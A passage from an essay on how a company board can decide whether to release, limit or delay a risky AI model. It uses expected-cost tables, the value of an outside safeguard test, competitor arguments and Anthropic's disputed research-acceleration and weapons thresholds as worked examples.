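Boards often overlook the options between release and delay. Suppose the company can limit the release to vetted customers, which would cut the expected harm by 90% and cost 4 units in lost business.

| Estimate used | Cost of full release | Cost of limited release | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lead, 5% | 50 | 9 | 10 |
| Ordinary average, 2.55% | 25.5 | 6.6 | 10 |
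| Logarithmic average, 0.7% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 10 |
| Chief executive, 0.1% | 1 | 4.1 | 10 |

Limited release is now the best choice under both averages and even by the safety lead's estimate. It also has the smallest maximum regret, 3.1, so the directors no longer need to decide which rule is correct.

The result depends on how well the limits work. If vetting only halves the harm, the ordinary average favours delay again and the logarithmic one narrowly favours full release. Limits on customers also don't prevent theft of the model or dangers from its use inside the company.

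Anthropic has used a version of this approach. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. In the invented dispute, however, the safety lead doubts the safeguards themselves, so she would probably want the company to restrict access even to the safeguarded version at first.

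### Delay for a named test

A delay is easier to justify if it buys information. The test is worth waiting for if:

chance that the result changes the decision × average saving when it does > cost of waiting

An outside team might need two weeks to attack the model's safeguards. If a three-month delay counts as a loss of 10 units, a two-week delay counts as a loss of about 1.5. The team finds the problem in 80 percent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of safe ones. If the team reports a problem, the company can still take the full three months to fix the model.

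| Estimate used | Decision without the test | After a clean result | After a bad result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lead, 5% | Delay | Delay | Delay | 0 |
| Ordinary average, 2.55% | Delay | Release | Delay | 4.2 |
| Logarithmic average, 0.7% | Release | Release | Delay | 5.2 |
| Chief executive, 0.1% | Release | Release | Delay | 0.3 |

For the logarithmic average, for example, the chance of a bad result is 5.5 percent. Such a result would raise the risk to about 10 percent, so delaying would save about 94 units. Multiplying this by the 5.5 percent chance gives an expected saving of 5.2 units.

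Neither adviser would order this test based on their own estimate. The safety lead would still want a delay after a clean result, and the chief executive thinks a bad result is too unlikely to justify spending two weeks. The board should still order the test, whichever average it uses. Directors who are unsure which adviser is right can learn more from the test than either adviser can, so they should not drop it just because both call it pointless.

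The board should name the test, who will run it, the deadline and the decision that will follow each result. It should also say what happens if the team misses the deadline. Otherwise the safety lead can keep asking for one more test, or the chief executive can let the deadline pass and launch.

### When rivals don't wait

All these calculations assume that a delay costs 10 units and prevents the harm. An executive may object that customers lost to a rival won't come back, and that a rival's model will cause the same harm anyway.

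Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its policy, saying that if careful companies pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic still promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

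The argument about rivals can be correct, but it needs numbers like any other. If there is a chance r that a rival will cause the same harm during the delay, waiting removes only the remaining share, and the cut-off for release rises from 1 percent to:

1% / (1 − r)

At r = 50 percent the cut-off is 2 percent, so a board that uses the ordinary average should still delay. It should release only if r is above about 61 percent. This calculation favours the executive's side because it assumes that two dangerous models do no more harm than one. The cost of delay should include any permanent loss of customers. If that raises the cost from 10 units to 30, the cut-off is 3 percent even without a dangerous rival, and a board that uses the ordinary average should release.

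A disagreement about rivals can therefore matter as much as the one about the virus, and directors with business experience may be better at judging it. They can ask which rival the executive means, what its model can do and when he expects it to be released. They can also compare his answers at past launches with what the rivals did next.

### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

A threshold set in advance seems to avoid most of these problems, because people choose it before they know whose side it will favour. But they can still disagree about whether a model has crossed it, as Anthropic's recent experience shows.

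Under the July wording of its policy, Anthropic crosses its threshold for AI that automates AI research if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI capabilities are progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Anthropic claimed in August that it was still below a factor of two, and METR's doubts about that claim came from a larger investigation. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared in November without most of the evidence METR found most informative, which was removed at Anthropic's request. According to Brinsa, most of METR's team thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3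 or three times as fast. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. A few days later, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not triggered the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to that decision.

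The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so whether to conclude that progress has doubled depends on who has the burden of proof. The evidence is probably too weak to show that it has, and clearly too weak for Anthropic to show that it has not. Brinsa also mentions that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, so Anthropic can reasonably argue that the later increase may look larger than it is. A board that sets a threshold should therefore say which side has the burden of proof and which period to compare with.

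Critics of thresholds also argue that companies can rewrite them under pressure. Anthropic revised the wording of this one in April and July, and revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. In the July revision, Anthropic clarified that AI could dramatically speed up research without crossing the threshold if other factors slowed overall progress by as much. It published the change and said it wanted to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, which had proved hard to define. That may be the whole reason, and a bad definition is worth correcting. But the executives who judge the risk assessments also propose these changes, so the board's required approval is an important check.

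As a simple safeguard, the board could apply new wording only from the next model onwards. If that is impractical, it can ask for the answer under both the old and the new wording. It should be much more suspicious of a revision that changes the answer.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had not crossed it either, but criticised Anthropic for relying on very few experts, only three for part of the chemical weapons work, and for not asking outsiders to check. For Mythos 5.2, no plan written with the model's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's decision that this version was also below the threshold, but wanted to know what higher score would have changed it.

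A board can require that the limit be set before testing starts. It can also set a lower warning level that triggers extra safeguards early, as *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes. For instance, if the limit is 6 out of 10 and the warning level is 4, a score of 5 would lead to stronger safeguards and another test, even if the safety lead and the chief executive still disagreed about what the score meant.
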